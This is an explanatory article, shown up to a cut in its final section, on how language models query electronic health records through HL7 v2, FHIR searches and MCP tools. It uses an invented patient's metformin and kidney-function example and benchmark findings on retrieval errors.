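# Giving language models access to electronic health records through FHIR and HL7

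## What are electronic health records, HL7 and FHIR?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software and database in which a hospital or practice keeps its patients' notes, results, medications and orders. Hospitals and researchers have begun to connect these records to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that clinicians can ask about a patient in ordinary words and get an answer drawn from the chart. Someone can put the patient's information in the model's prompt, or the model can use tools to request specific items from the record as it works. These tools need a record system that other software can query. The usual standard for such queries is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire"), the newest in a family of standards from the organization Health Level Seven (HL7).

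### What a record holds

Part of a health record is coded data, such as a potassium of 4.1, a prescription for 40 mg of furosemide or a diagnosis code for heart failure. Each item sits in a named field, so a computer can sort, count and compare the entries. The rest is free text that clinicians type or dictate, such as admission notes, nursing notes, radiology and pathology reports, and discharge summaries. A program can easily put ten years of kidney tests in order, but finding out why a doctor stopped a drug usually requires reading the note, because nobody entered the reason in a field.

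The boundary between coded data and free text is not always clear. *Observation Reporting*, the chapter on test results in an older HL7 standard, allows a sender to put the words "congestive heart failure" into a field meant for a code, with no code attached. A person can understand the entry, but a program looking for the code will miss it.

Most hospitals run separate systems for the laboratory, pharmacy, radiology and billing. HL7's standards began as a way to move data between them.

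### A lab result as a v2 message

HL7 v2 dates from 1987 and is the oldest of the three forms that matter here. Systems use it to send each other short text messages when there is an event such as an admission, an order or a new result. The message below is invented and omits several fields that a real message would have. It reports a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

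```
MSH|^~\&|LAB|CITYHOSP|EHR|CITYHOSP|20260312091500||ORU^R01^ORU_R01|00417|P|2.5
PID|1||483920^^^CITYHOSP^MR||DOE^JANE||19580704|F
OBR|1||L77812|CREA^Creatinine^L|||20260312074000
OBX|1|NM|2160-0^Creatinine^LN^CREA^Creatinine^L||1.8|mg/dL|0.6-1.1|H|||F|||20260312074000
```

Each line is a segment and starts with a three-letter code. Vertical bars separate the fields, and carets separate the parts of a field. The MSH segment is the header. It shows that the laboratory system is sending the message to the record system at 9:15 on 12 March 2026, and ORU^R01 marks the message as a result that the receiver did not have to request. PID identifies the patient, Jane Doe, by hospital number, date of birth and sex. OBR describes the test or panel of tests that the results belong to.

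The result itself is in the OBX segment. NM means the value is a number. The next field identifies the test twice, first with a code from LOINC, an international list of test codes, and then with the laboratory's own code, CREA. The later fields contain the value, the unit, the normal range, H for high, F for final and the time of the observation. Each OBX segment holds one result, so a panel of four electrolytes takes four segments.

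### CDA documents

The Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), which HL7 first published in 2000, is a standard for whole documents, such as a discharge summary or a specialist's letter. A CDA document is a file in XML, a format that labels each part of a text with tags. It must contain text that a person can read, and it may also contain coded entries for software. Someone can sign and archive the document as a whole. The standard does not specify how to send the document, but one common way is inside the OBX segment of a v2 message. CDA works well for sending a patient's summary to another hospital, but it is clumsy for a program that needs one creatinine value, because the program has to obtain the whole document and extract the value from it.

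### The same result in FHIR

FHIR divides the record into small units called resources, such as Patient, Encounter (a hospital visit), Observation (a single result) and MedicationRequest (a prescription). The first draft appeared in 2011. Release 4, from 2019, was the first in which HL7 declared parts of the standard stable. Release 5 followed in 2023, and HL7 has since put a sixth release to a vote. Laws in the United States and elsewhere now require FHIR interfaces in parts of the health system.

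Here is Jane Doe's result as an Observation in JSON, a common format for exchanging data on the web. The example uses plain names in the "system" entries, where a live system would use formal identifiers.

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "obs-5531",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "coding": [
    { "system": "LOINC", "code": "2160-0", "display": "Creatinine" },
    { "system": "City Hospital codes", "code": "CREA" } ] },
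  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/p201" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-12T07:40:00-05:00",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 1.8, "unit": "mg/dL" },
  "interpretation": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "H" } ] } ],
  "referenceRange": [ { "text": "0.6-1.1" } ]
}
```

The mapping from the OBX fields to the FHIR elements comes from HL7's *ConceptMap segment obx to observation* (2025), a guide for converting one into the other.

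| v2 field | In the example | Where it goes in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| PID-3, patient identifier | 483920 | Into a separate Patient resource, to which `subject` points |
| OBX-2, value type | NM (a number) | Determines that the value belongs in `valueQuantity` |
| OBX-3, test | 2160-0 and CREA | `code` |
| OBX-5 and OBX-6, value and unit | 1.8 mg/dL | `valueQuantity` |
| OBX-7, normal range | 0.6-1.1 | `referenceRange` |
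| OBX-8, flag | H (high) | `interpretation` |
| OBX-11, result status | F (final) | `status` |
| OBX-14, time of observation | 7:40 on 12 March | `effectiveDateTime` |

Even this simple conversion involves some judgement. The v2 message gave no time zone, so the converting software had to supply one. The value type can cause more trouble, because some laboratories send a reading that is off an instrument's scale as a text string, such as ">300", instead of a number. HL7's mapping puts strings in a different element, `valueString`, so a program that filters on numeric values will miss the result, which may well be the most abnormal one in the chart.

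### Sending data and asking for it

The two examples carry the same facts but are sent for different reasons. An event triggers a v2 message. For example, the laboratory system sends a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving system takes whatever arrives. HL7's stated reason for this design is that the ordering system would otherwise have to keep polling the laboratory until the result was ready.

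A FHIR server normally sends data when a program requests it. The program can read a single resource by its id or search for resources. In the two requests below, [base] stands for the server's address.

```
GET [base]/Patient/p201
GET [base]/Observation?patient=p201&code=2160-0
```

The first returns Jane Doe's Patient resource. The second returns the Observations on the server that contain her id and the LOINC code for creatinine.

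According to Ringholm's *FHIR for HL7v2 experts* (2023), a guide from a European training firm, the key difference between the two standards is that a v2 feed streams current updates to receiving systems, which each keep their own copy, while FHIR is mostly used to search for and fetch data that stays at its source. This makes FHIR important for language models, because a model cannot get last year's creatinine result from a feed of today's events unless other software has been storing the feed and can search it.

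HL7 v2 also defines queries, and FHIR also defines event messages, but few systems use FHIR messaging in practice. According to Health Intersections' *Question* (2016), most implementers use FHIR's web interface, which has no messaging events. Ringholm reports that far more data still moves by v2 than by FHIR and expects both to remain in use for a long time. A hospital may therefore use v2 messages to bring results into the record and then a FHIR server to give them out.

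HL7 lets each FHIR server's operator choose which types of resource and kinds of request to support, and requires only that the server publish a statement listing them. Another standard, SMART on FHIR, covers login and permissions.

### How resources link together

The result in the OBX segment belongs to Jane Doe because it comes after her PID segment in the same message. The OBX segment itself doesn't name her. A FHIR resource has to make sense by itself, so it carries an explicit link, called a reference, which in the example is `Patient/p201`. The id p201 works like a database key and is separate from the hospital number 483920, which is stored inside the Patient resource.

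References run in one direction. The Observation points to the Patient, but as HL7 explains, the Patient does not normally list the resources that point to it. To find Jane Doe's results, a program has to search for Observations whose subject is p201. A full conversion of her message would add more links. According to Ringholm, the OBR segment becomes a DiagnosticReport, which points to the Observations it groups and to a ServiceRequest with the order details. Larger messages can turn into tens or even hundreds of resources.

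A patient's chart in FHIR is therefore a graph, a set of points joined by links. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows one drawn from a real, de-identified record. The patient comes to the emergency department (one Encounter) with one or more conditions. Staff record heart rate and blood pressure, and each of these Observations links to the procedure that produced it. The hospital then admits the patient (a second Encounter), and a doctor requests 40 mg of furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. To find out whether creatinine rose after such a prescription, a program has to find the MedicationRequest and the right Observations, check that they share a patient and perhaps a visit, and compare the dates.

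The same record shows that such a graph can store the same kind of information in different ways. Of its three MedicationRequests, two refer to a separate Medication resource for the drug, while the third contains the drug's details. A program that only follows links will identify two of the drugs, and one that reads only the requests will identify one.

### Codes, profiles and local variation

Code systems let software match different names for the same thing. One laboratory may print "Creatinine" and another "S-Crea", but if both attach the LOINC code 2160-0, software can treat the results as the same test. LOINC covers tests and measurements, SNOMED CT covers clinical findings and much more, and RxNorm covers drugs in the United States.

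The codes help only where hospitals use them. Before standard lists existed, institutions invented their own codes, which worked well enough internally but, according to HL7's v2 chapter, made it hard to pool data from several institutions. That chapter encourages LOINC but does not require it. FHIR's general rules are no stricter. HL7's *Resource Observation*, the Release 4 definition, lists LOINC only as an example of what `code` may contain. It makes only `status` and `code` compulsory, so an Observation with no value, date or patient is still valid FHIR. Even where hospitals use LOINC, a search can miss results, because creatinine has separate codes for serum, whole blood and urine, and a search for one will not return the others.

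HL7 deliberately kept the core of FHIR small. The core covers what most systems need, and anything rarer goes into an extension, an added field that includes the URL of its definition. Extensions are a normal part of FHIR, and programs can safely ignore most of them. But modifier extensions can change the meaning of the data around them, for instance by negating it. Software that ignores one could mistake a finding the doctor ruled out for one the patient has.

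A profile, by contrast, is a published set of rules that narrows the choices for using a resource in a particular setting. It can make an optional element compulsory or fix the code system. HL7 has a profile for vital signs, and countries, vendors and individual hospitals write their own. Two servers that both "support FHIR" may still be hard to query in the same way, but following the same profile makes this much easier.

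Suppose two hospitals each have a patient with a penicillin allergy. The first stores it under a standard code as an AllergyIntolerance, the FHIR resource meant for allergies. The second fills its FHIR server from a v2 feed that does not distinguish allergies from other observations, so the allergy arrives as an Observation under a local code. HL7 accepts this in its definition of Observation when the source gives no way to tell them apart. A program that searches for AllergyIntolerance resources will find the allergy at the first hospital. At the second it may get an empty list, the same result as for a patient with no recorded allergies. HL7 considers a single consistent set of rules for converting v2 to FHIR unrealistic even within a region, and expects mappings to be worked out separately for each implementation.

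### Models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and a long hospital chart can exceed it. A model can only produce text, so to get a record it writes a tool call, which is a structured request, such as one for all of patient p201's Observations. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a language model that repeatedly makes tool calls, reads the results and decides what to do next. Knorr and colleagues gave their agent one tool that fetches all of a patient's resources of a given type and another that runs Python code to filter and calculate, with a limit of six turns per question. They also instructed the agent to print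 a sample whenever it was unsure how a resource was laid out, which is sensible because hospitals differ so much. Many tests of such agents, including this one, use MIMIC-IV, a public research dataset of de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

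## How does a model look something up in a record?

Suppose that on 16 March 2026 a clinician opens the chart of Jane Doe, the invented patient whose creatinine came back at 1.8 mg/dL four days earlier. The clinician asks whether her kidneys still work well enough for her current dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug that the kidneys remove from the body. When the kidneys work poorly, metformin may contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

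To answer, the model needs her dose, a recent measure of her kidney function and the dosing rule. The chart contains the dose and the kidney results but not the rule. The application has already given the model the patient ID for the open chart, p201, so the model does not have to search for her by name.

### Finding the prescription

The model starts with her medications. Its tool call leads to this FHIR search:

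```
GET [base]/MedicationRequest?patient=p201&status=active&intent=order,plan
    &_include=MedicationRequest:medication
```

Apart from the status filter, this is the query for a patient's medications in HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, a set of FHIR profiles for American systems. An ampersand means "and", and a comma means "or". `_include` tells the server to add the Medication resource each prescription refers to, which saves a separate request for each drug.

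The server returns a Bundle, which is FHIR's container for a list of resources. This one is shortened to the metformin entries.

```
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "total": 3,
  "entry": [
    { "search": { "mode": "match" },
      "resource": {
        "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
        "id": "mr-88",
        "status": "active",
        "intent": "order",
        "medicationReference": { "reference": "Medication/m14" },
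        "subject": { "reference": "Patient/p201" },
        "dosageInstruction": [ { "text": "1 tablet twice daily with meals" } ] } },
    { "search": { "mode": "include" },
      "resource": {
        "resourceType": "Medication",
        "id": "m14",
        "code": { "text": "Metformin 1000 mg tablet" } } }
  ]
}
```

The drug's name and strength are in Medication m14, not in the prescription, so the model has to follow the reference to find that Jane Doe takes 2000 mg of metformin a day. The total of 3 counts only the prescriptions that matched the search, not the drug records returned with them.

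US Core requires a server that keeps drugs in separate Medication resources to support `_include` for them. But if the server can't retrieve a linked drug, perhaps because the drug's record is on another server, it should leave the drug out without reporting an error, under FHIR's general rules. The software should therefore check that every prescription came back with its drug.

### Finding the kidney result

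Doctors usually judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a laboratory can calculate from creatinine, age and sex. The LOINC code for the 2021 creatinine formula is 98979-8, so the model searches for the latest result under that code.

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=p201&code=98979-8&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The minus sign puts the newest result first, and `_count=1` limits the reply to one. The server returns an empty Bundle.

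```
{ "resourceType": "Bundle", "type": "searchset", "total": 0 }
```

Jane Doe may still have had an eGFR that was recorded under a different code. The code changes when the formula does, and LOINC (2022) advises laboratories to create a new result field so that older results keep their original meaning. LOINC's group of eGFR tests, *LG50986-5*, includes separate codes for Black and non-Black patients under an older formula, and others for formulas that also use cystatin C, a protein in the blood. By default, FHIR servers match only the exact codes in a search, so the model searches again with five codes from the group.

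```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=p201
    &code=98979-8,98980-6,94677-2,88293-6,88294-4&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

This time the server returns an eGFR of 41 from 9 June 2025, under an older code. The result is genuine but nine months old, and a model that stopped here would miss what has happened since. So the model also searches for creatinine results from that date onwards.

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=p201&code=2160-0&date=ge2025-06-09&_sort=-date
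```

The prefix `ge` means "on or after", and a second date with `le` would set the end of the range. The server returns the Observation from 12 March, obs-5531, with a value of 1.8 mg/dL and the status "final". The laboratory did not report an eGFR with it, so the model has to calculate one.

In a date filter, a date without a time covers the whole day. HL7 describes time zones in searches as a very difficult area that its community is still debating, so a search for "today's" results could miss a blood test from around midnight.

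### Checking the units and calculating

The formula, from the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, also uses the patient's age and sex. The model reads Patient/p201, which gives her date of birth as 4 July 1958 and her sex as female. If it has a tool for running code, it can then do the calculation in Python.

```
scr, age = 1.8, 67       # creatinine in mg/dL, age in years
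k, a = 0.7, -0.241       # constants for women
egfr = (142 * min(scr/k, 1)**a * max(scr/k, 1)**-1.200
        * 0.9938**age * 1.012)
print(round(egfr, 1))    # prints 30.5
```

The formula requires creatinine in mg/dL. Many laboratories outside the United States report it in micromoles per litre, and in that unit Jane Doe's result would be 159. Entering 159 gives an obviously wrong eGFR of about 0.1. Entering the correct mg/dL value but using the constants for men gives 41, which is much more dangerous because it looks reasonable and happens to match last June's result.

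FHIR lets a program search for values above or below a number, but if the request leaves out the unit, the server compares the numbers regardless of unit. A search for creatinine above 1.5 would then return a normal result of 70 micromoles per litre.

### Applying the dosing rule

The developer can put the drug label in the prompt or provide a tool that looks it up. Otherwise the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets* (2025), a US label, has these rules for adults:

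| eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | Do not use; stop if the patient already takes it |
| 30 to 45 | Starting is not recommended |
| Falls below 45 during treatment | Weigh the benefits and risks of continuing |

The label's maximum dose is 2550 mg a day, and its kidney section gives no lower maximum for an eGFR between 30 and 45. Jane Doe's 2000 mg is therefore within the US limit, but her doctor should reconsider the treatment. If her creatinine were 1.9 instead of 1.8, her eGFR would be about 29 and she would have to stop taking the drug.

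The answer would be different in Europe. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific conclusions* recommend 1000 mg a day for patients in stage 3b of kidney disease, the stage Jane Doe has reached. Product information from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, sets 1000 mg as the maximum daily dose for a filtration rate of 30 to 44. She takes twice that. A model could retrieve every fact correctly and still give the wrong advice by applying another country's rule, so the developer should specify which label to use.

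A good answer would let the clinician check each fact:

> Her eGFR is about 30.5, which I calculated from a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL on 12 March 2026 (obs-5531). Her last reported eGFR, calculated with an older formula, was 41 on 9 June 2025 (obs-4410). She takes metformin 1000 mg twice daily (mr-88, m14). The US label advises weighing benefits and risks below 45 and stopping below 30. It does not require stopping at her current level, but she is close to the limit, so it may be worth repeating the test.

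The application can turn the resource ids into links. Knorr and colleagues give their agent a similar instruction: "Every claim must trace to a print() output or computation." This makes an answer easier to check, but it cannot reveal a result that the model never retrieved.

### Empty results, errors and missing pages

When a search fails, the server sends an error code in the 400s or 500s, usually with details in a resource called an OperationOutcome. In FHIR, a valid search that finds nothing still counts as a success. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes*, for example, specifies that Infoway's own interface returns code 200, the standard web code for success, for such a search.

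HL7's rules lead to quite different replies depending on what went wrong.

| Situation | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| The patient never had the test | Empty Bundle |
| The test is in the record under another code | Empty Bundle |
| The patient id does not exist | Empty Bundle, perhaps with a warning |
| The date has the wrong format | Error |
| The server does not support one of the filters | The server ignores the filter and returns extra results |
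| There are too many results for one page | First page, with a link to the next |

A model cannot tell from an empty Bundle alone whether a test was never done or was recorded under a code it didn't search for. It can try other codes or search by the test's name with `code:text=creatinine`. If it still finds nothing, the safe answer is to say that it found no result and what it searched for.

A server that ignores a filter can return too many records. If the server in the example did not support the status filter, it would also return prescriptions that Jane Doe's doctors had stopped, and the model might mistake one of them for her current dose. The server must include a "self" link in the Bundle that lists the filters it used, and HL7's newer search rules require the receiving software to check it. A program can also ask for strict handling, in which the server rejects filters it does not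 support, but servers don't have to comply.

A filter can also leave out important records even when it works as designed. In HL7's example, a search for allergies with the status "active" omits every allergy with no recorded status, which HL7 considers probably unsafe. A second search for allergies with no status will find them.

Servers may also split long lists into pages. Microsoft's FHIR service returns at most 1000 resources per page, according to its *Overview of search*. Canvas Medical, a vendor of record systems, allows at most 100 and warns that this may change. The average patient in one research dataset had about 9,000 resources, which would take about 90 requests at 100 per page. A tool that reads only the first page may miss most of the chart.

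Sorting also needs a check. HL7 says servers should follow the requested order but does not require it. If a server ignored `_sort`, `_count=1` would return an arbitrary result instead of the latest. Ordinary software can handle most of these checks before any data reaches the model, and it is better suited to them because it runs them the same way every time.

### Three ways to build the tools

In the metformin example the model wrote its own FHIR searches. Developers can also give it simpler tools. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, a test of question answering over MIMIC-IV records, compared several arrangements built from three parts: a tool for writing FHIR queries, a set of fixed retrieval tools and a tool for running code. For Jane Doe's creatinine the main designs would work like this:

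| Design | What the model writes | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Its own queries | `Observation?patient=p201&code=2160-0&_sort=-date` | Her creatinine results |
| Fixed retrieval | "Observation" and "p201" | All her Observations |
| Retrieval and code | The same two items, then a Python program | Whatever the program prints |

A model that writes its own queries can retrieve what it needs with little irrelevant data, but it has to use both the FHIR search rules and the hospital's codes correctly. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that was asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for LOINC code 9279-1, found nothing, and answered that there was no such observation. A nurse or monitor had recorded a rate of 21 at two in the morning, but the dataset stored it under a local code, 220210. The agent's query was valid and would have worked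 at a hospital that used LOINC for this measurement.

With **fixed retrieval tools**, the developer writes the query and the model fills in a few values. Knorr and colleagues' retrieval tool takes only a resource type and a patient id. When the model requests Medication resources, which have no direct link to the patient, the tool first fetches the prescriptions and then follows their references. The developer can also build in paging and error checks, so they don't depend on the model.

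With such a broad tool, a request for one creatinine result returns every blood pressure and laboratory result in the chart, which may not fit in the context window. The model can also choose the wrong resource type. For one question in FHIR-AgentBench, the agent had to count how many times a patient had ostomy output (fluid collected through a surgical opening). It fetched 98 Procedure resources, found no match and answered zero. The correct answer was 68, and the measurements were all in Observation resources.

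A developer could instead write narrower tools, such as one that returns the latest creatinine. This would make the metformin question easier to answer and would let the hospital choose and test the codes in advance. But someone has to anticipate each kind of question, and if the tool's list omits a code, the tool will miss results recorded under that code for every patient.

With a tool for running code, the model can fetch a large set of resources and keep them outside its context window while a program filters, sorts and counts them. The model sees only what the program prints. This suits FHIR data because a short program can read a thousand nested resources more reliably than a model can. In Lee and colleagues' test, an agent with fixed retrieval, code and several turns did best, but it answered only half the questions correctly.

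The program can also contain mistakes, some of which don't produce an error message. In one case an agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, during the last hospital visit. It fetched all 77 MedicationRequests but looked for the name only in the field for drugs written directly into the prescription. These prescriptions referred to separate Medication resources, so the program counted zero instead of one. A model that Knorr and colleagues trained specifically on such questions still followed these references inconsistently. The hospital also has to run the code in an isolated environment, since nobody has reviewed it beforehand.

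The right field to search is not always clear. Lee and colleagues say it is a common error to filter laboratory results by readable name instead of code, but Knorr and colleagues, working with the same benchmark, describe matching the name as a necessary step in finding a laboratory value. Names can vary in spelling and capitalization. Codes are precise but may be local ones that the model has never seen. The model can print a few examples first to check which field will work.

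Some questions need more than one call. One of Lee and colleagues' agents was asked whether a patient had an ultrasound-guided procedure during the first hospital visit. It used its only retrieval call to find the visit, so it could not look for the procedure. The metformin question took five requests, and the model chose three of them only after seeing an earlier result.

### LLMonFHIR, an early example

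LLMonFHIR, an iPhone app from Stanford that let patients ask about their own records, was an early version of the fixed-tool design. A preprint appeared in 2024, and *LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the physicians' evaluation. The app used a November 2023 preview of GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

The app gave the model a list of identifiers, each with a resource's type, name and date, and the model chose which ones to open, so it did not have to guess codes or write queries. The app first shortened the list to the patient's active outpatient medications and the most recent result of each laboratory test. For Jane Doe, it would probably have kept the creatinine of 1.8 but removed the earlier results, so the model could not have seen how quickly her kidney function was getting worse.

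Five doctors tested the app on six synthetic patients, asking seven questions about each, for a total of 210 answers. The median accuracy score was 5 out of 5. The question about recent laboratory values scored lowest, with a median of 4 and scores across the whole range, mostly because the model failed to retrieve the right results. When it found them, the doctors generally thought its summaries were accurate. The model also requested different resources when different doctors asked the same question, and about 20% of its summaries of a patient's conditions left some out. Six synthetic charts are too few to show how the app would have done with real ones, but the model's retrieval problems also appeared in later tests on real records.

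### Using data from HL7 v2

Many hospitals still send laboratory results as HL7 v2 messages, which a model can read if somebody pastes them into the prompt. To look up older results, the model needs other software to collect the messages in a searchable store.

Typically, a program called an interface engine receives Jane Doe's result from the laboratory and sends back an acknowledgement. It uses her hospital number, 483920, to find Patient p201, converts the OBX segment into an Observation and saves it on a FHIR server. The model can then search for it like any other resource. A hospital could instead save the results in an ordinary database and write a retrieval tool for that, without using FHIR.

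The store has to keep up with changes as well as new results. If the laboratory corrects a creatinine, it sends another message with the status C in OBX-11. The software should update the earlier Observation, because if it adds a second one, the model will find two values for the same blood sample. Hospitals also sometimes discover that they have two charts for one person and send a message to merge them. A store that misses this message will leave some of the patient's results under the old number, where a search for p201 won't find them. Unless the hospital loads older data separately, the store's history begins on the day somebody connected the feed.

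HL7 v2 has query messages. In the newer form, called query by parameter, one system sends a QBP message with a query's name and parameter values, and the other replies with an RSP message. The reply has a status code that distinguishes "no data found" from an application error. Both systems must already support the query, so a program cannot combine filters as freely as it can in FHIR.

The best-established uses of v2 queries are fairly narrow. Hospitals use them to find a patient's identifiers from a name and date of birth, and American clinics use them to get vaccination histories from state registries. The standard also defines queries for laboratory results, but a developer cannot assume that a hospital's laboratory system will answer them. If a suitable query exists, a developer can wrap it in a tool for the model. A searchable store is much more practical for general questions about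 a chart.

The extra steps can delay data. HL7 guarantees that a FHIR search is current only at the moment the server runs it, and a server that depends on a v2 feed can return only what the feed has already delivered. If the interface engine has a backlog, this morning's creatinine result may be in the laboratory system but not yet available to the model.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

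The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a general standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. A hospital can build one MCP server for its record system, and any AI application that supports the protocol can connect to it. Without a common standard, the hospital might need a separate connector for each AI product.

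The application first asks the MCP server for a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a definition of the values it accepts. A tool for the metformin question might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "get_latest_result",
  "description": "Latest final result of one laboratory test for the open chart",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "loinc_code": { "type": "string" } },
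    "required": ["loinc_code"]
  }
}
```

The application passes these definitions to the model. When the model writes a call to `get_latest_result` with the code 2160-0, the application forwards it to the MCP server, which runs a FHIR search and sends back the result. The record system doesn't need to support MCP, because the MCP server can translate the call into a request the system accepts.

MCP standardizes this exchange but not the tools. One hospital might offer `get_latest_result`, another a tool that accepts any FHIR query, and a third no tool for prescriptions. At the third hospital, the model could not find Jane Doe's metformin dose, even if the connection worked. Any of the three designs can run over MCP, which doesn't change their strengths or weaknesses.

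MCP also does not translate local codes or convert v2 messages, and other standards handle login to the record system and permissions. MCP lets a server mark a tool's reply as an error, but an empty Bundle is a successful reply unless the developer decides to treat it differently. The developer could, for example, make `get_latest_result` return the codes it searched and the words "no result found under these codes", so that the model does not conclude from a failed search that nobody ordered the test.

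## Why not give the model the whole record at once?

The metformin question took five requests, and a mistake in any of them could have led to a wrong answer. It would be simpler to put Jane Doe's whole chart in the prompt and ask the question once. This works well for patients with short records. But many charts are too long to fit, and even when a chart fits, models tend to overlook parts of it.

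People also use "full information upfront" for several different arrangements, from a doctor's three-line summary to a raw export of the database.

### Four kinds of upfront information

The shortest input is a case summary by someone who already knows the patient, such as "67-year-old woman, takes metformin 1000 mg twice daily, creatinine 1.8 on 12 March." Medical exam questions usually have this form. The writer has already done the hard part, choosing the few facts in the chart that matter. A model that answers correctly from the summary can apply the metformin dosing rule, but it might not have found the creatinine result in the chart by itself.

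Software can put the entire raw record in the prompt, so nobody has to decide what matters. If the record is too long for the context window, the software usually keeps as many of the newest entries as fit and drops the older ones.

A developer can instead write a fixed rule, such as "current medications, diagnoses and the last 12 months of test results", and apply it to every patient. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025) describes a system that fetches the patient's demographics, history, medications and conditions from a FHIR server, then uses a small language model to turn the JSON into a short summary for the main prompt. For Jane Doe, the 12-month rule would include this month's creatinine and last June's eGFR but miss any older results. The rule also depends on prewritten FHIR searches, so local codes, ignored filters and missing pages can still cause errors.

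The fourth arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the record into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and puts the best few dozen in the prompt. A keyword search looks for shared words. A dense search converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a question about kidney function can find a note about "renal impairment". If the limit is 50 passages, the software leaves out everything ranked 51st or lower.

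The table compares these four with an agent that chooses its own queries.

| Arrangement | Who selects the data | What can go missing | Cost and delay | Data the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case summary | A clinician | Whatever the writer left out | Clinician's time; tiny prompt | Very little |
| Raw record | Nobody, apart from a cut-off | Old entries; facts the model overlooks | Highest cost; one long call | Everything that fits |
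| Fixed packet | The developer, in advance | Anything outside the rule | Predictable; one call | The same categories for every patient |
| Search excerpts | Search software | Passages that rank too low | Low; needs a searchable index | Selected passages, some irrelevant |
| Agent | The model | Anything it doesn't request | Often low; several calls in sequence | Whatever it requests |

A raw export exposes more private data than the other methods. Jane Doe's psychiatric notes have no bearing on her metformin dose, but the model would receive them anyway. With search, the model sees only excerpts, but the hospital also has to protect the search index, which may hold a second copy of the notes. An agent may read only a few entries, but its tools may have access to the whole chart.

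If all the information is in the prompt, a hospital only has to save the prompt to be able to check later what the model received. With an agent, it has to save every tool call and reply. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that discarded the raw tool results after each step to save space, but kept its calls, reasoning and draft answer. If a hospital stored only what the agent kept, a reviewer could not tell whether the model had misread a result or never received it. Running the query again later might not help, because the laboratory may have corrected the result.

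### How big is a record?

In the dataset that Lee and colleagues used, the average patient's record contains about 9,000 resources and takes up about 3 million tokens as FHIR JSON. Of the nine models that Cahoon and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 2.5 models had the largest context windows, at 1 million tokens each. GPT-5.4's was 272,000 tokens. The average record is about three times the size of the largest windows and eleven times the size of GPT-5.4's.

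Free-text notes can be just as long. For *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) collected the notes from hospital stays of at least a week. The notes from each stay averaged between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens, depending on the task, with a maximum of 1.4 million.

Much of the JSON is punctuation and field names. Jane Doe's creatinine result took about 490 characters in the first section's example. The same result fits on one line of 72 characters:

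```
2026-03-12 07:40 | Creatinine 1.8 mg/dL | H (0.6-1.1) | final | obs-5531
```

That is about a seventh of the length. Characters are only a rough guide to tokens, but a similar saving across the whole record would reduce it to about 440,000 tokens. The names of medical codes limit how much shorter the record can get. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical code takes 8 to 20 tokens when written out as text. For 9,000 entries, the names would take 72,000 to 180,000 tokens, before any values or dates.

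| Form of the average record | Approximate tokens | Fits in 272,000? | Fits in 1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FHIR JSON | 3,000,000 | No | No |
| One line per resource | 440,000 | No | Yes |
| Names of the codes only | 72,000 to 180,000 | Yes | Yes |

The one-line version leaves out the LOINC code, the laboratory's own code and the time zone, which a clinician would rarely miss. It is riskier to remove the resource id, which links the answer back to its source, or the status, which distinguishes a final result from one entered in error.

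General-purpose compression seems to be a poor substitute for choosing the fields carefully. Kaul and colleagues tried shortening the text automatically and turning it into images, and both made the models' answers considerably worse. Their questions were about groups of 10 to 50 synthetic patients, so the effect on a single chart could differ.

The format can also change the model's answer. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, gave models the prescriptions of 200 synthetic patients and asked which drugs were active. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 out of 1 with JSON and 0.91 with plain sentences that listed the active drugs first. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, scored 0.996 with JSON and 0.985 with sentences, but 0.874 with a timeline that mixed active and old prescriptions. A developer therefore has to test the compact format with the model the hospital will use.

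Removing repeats may save more tokens than changing the format. Pator's simulated patients had a new MedicationRequest for every refill, so 25 years of treatment could produce hundreds of entries for a handful of drugs. Notes also contain repeats because clinicians copy text from one day to the next. Cahoon and colleagues used a model to rewrite notes as dated facts and remove the duplicates. In a sample of 25 patients, this cut the average length from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000. But a model has to read everything first, and if it drops a fact by mistake, later answers can't use that fact.

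### Long prompts and search on real records

Myers and colleagues compared long prompts with search on three tasks, using notes from 200 real hospital stays for each. The models had to list the patient's scans, work out which antibiotics the patient had received for a serious infection, and identify the main diagnoses. They received either the most recent notes or up to 60 short passages from a dense search, which came to about 8,000 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek R1, scored out of 100 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

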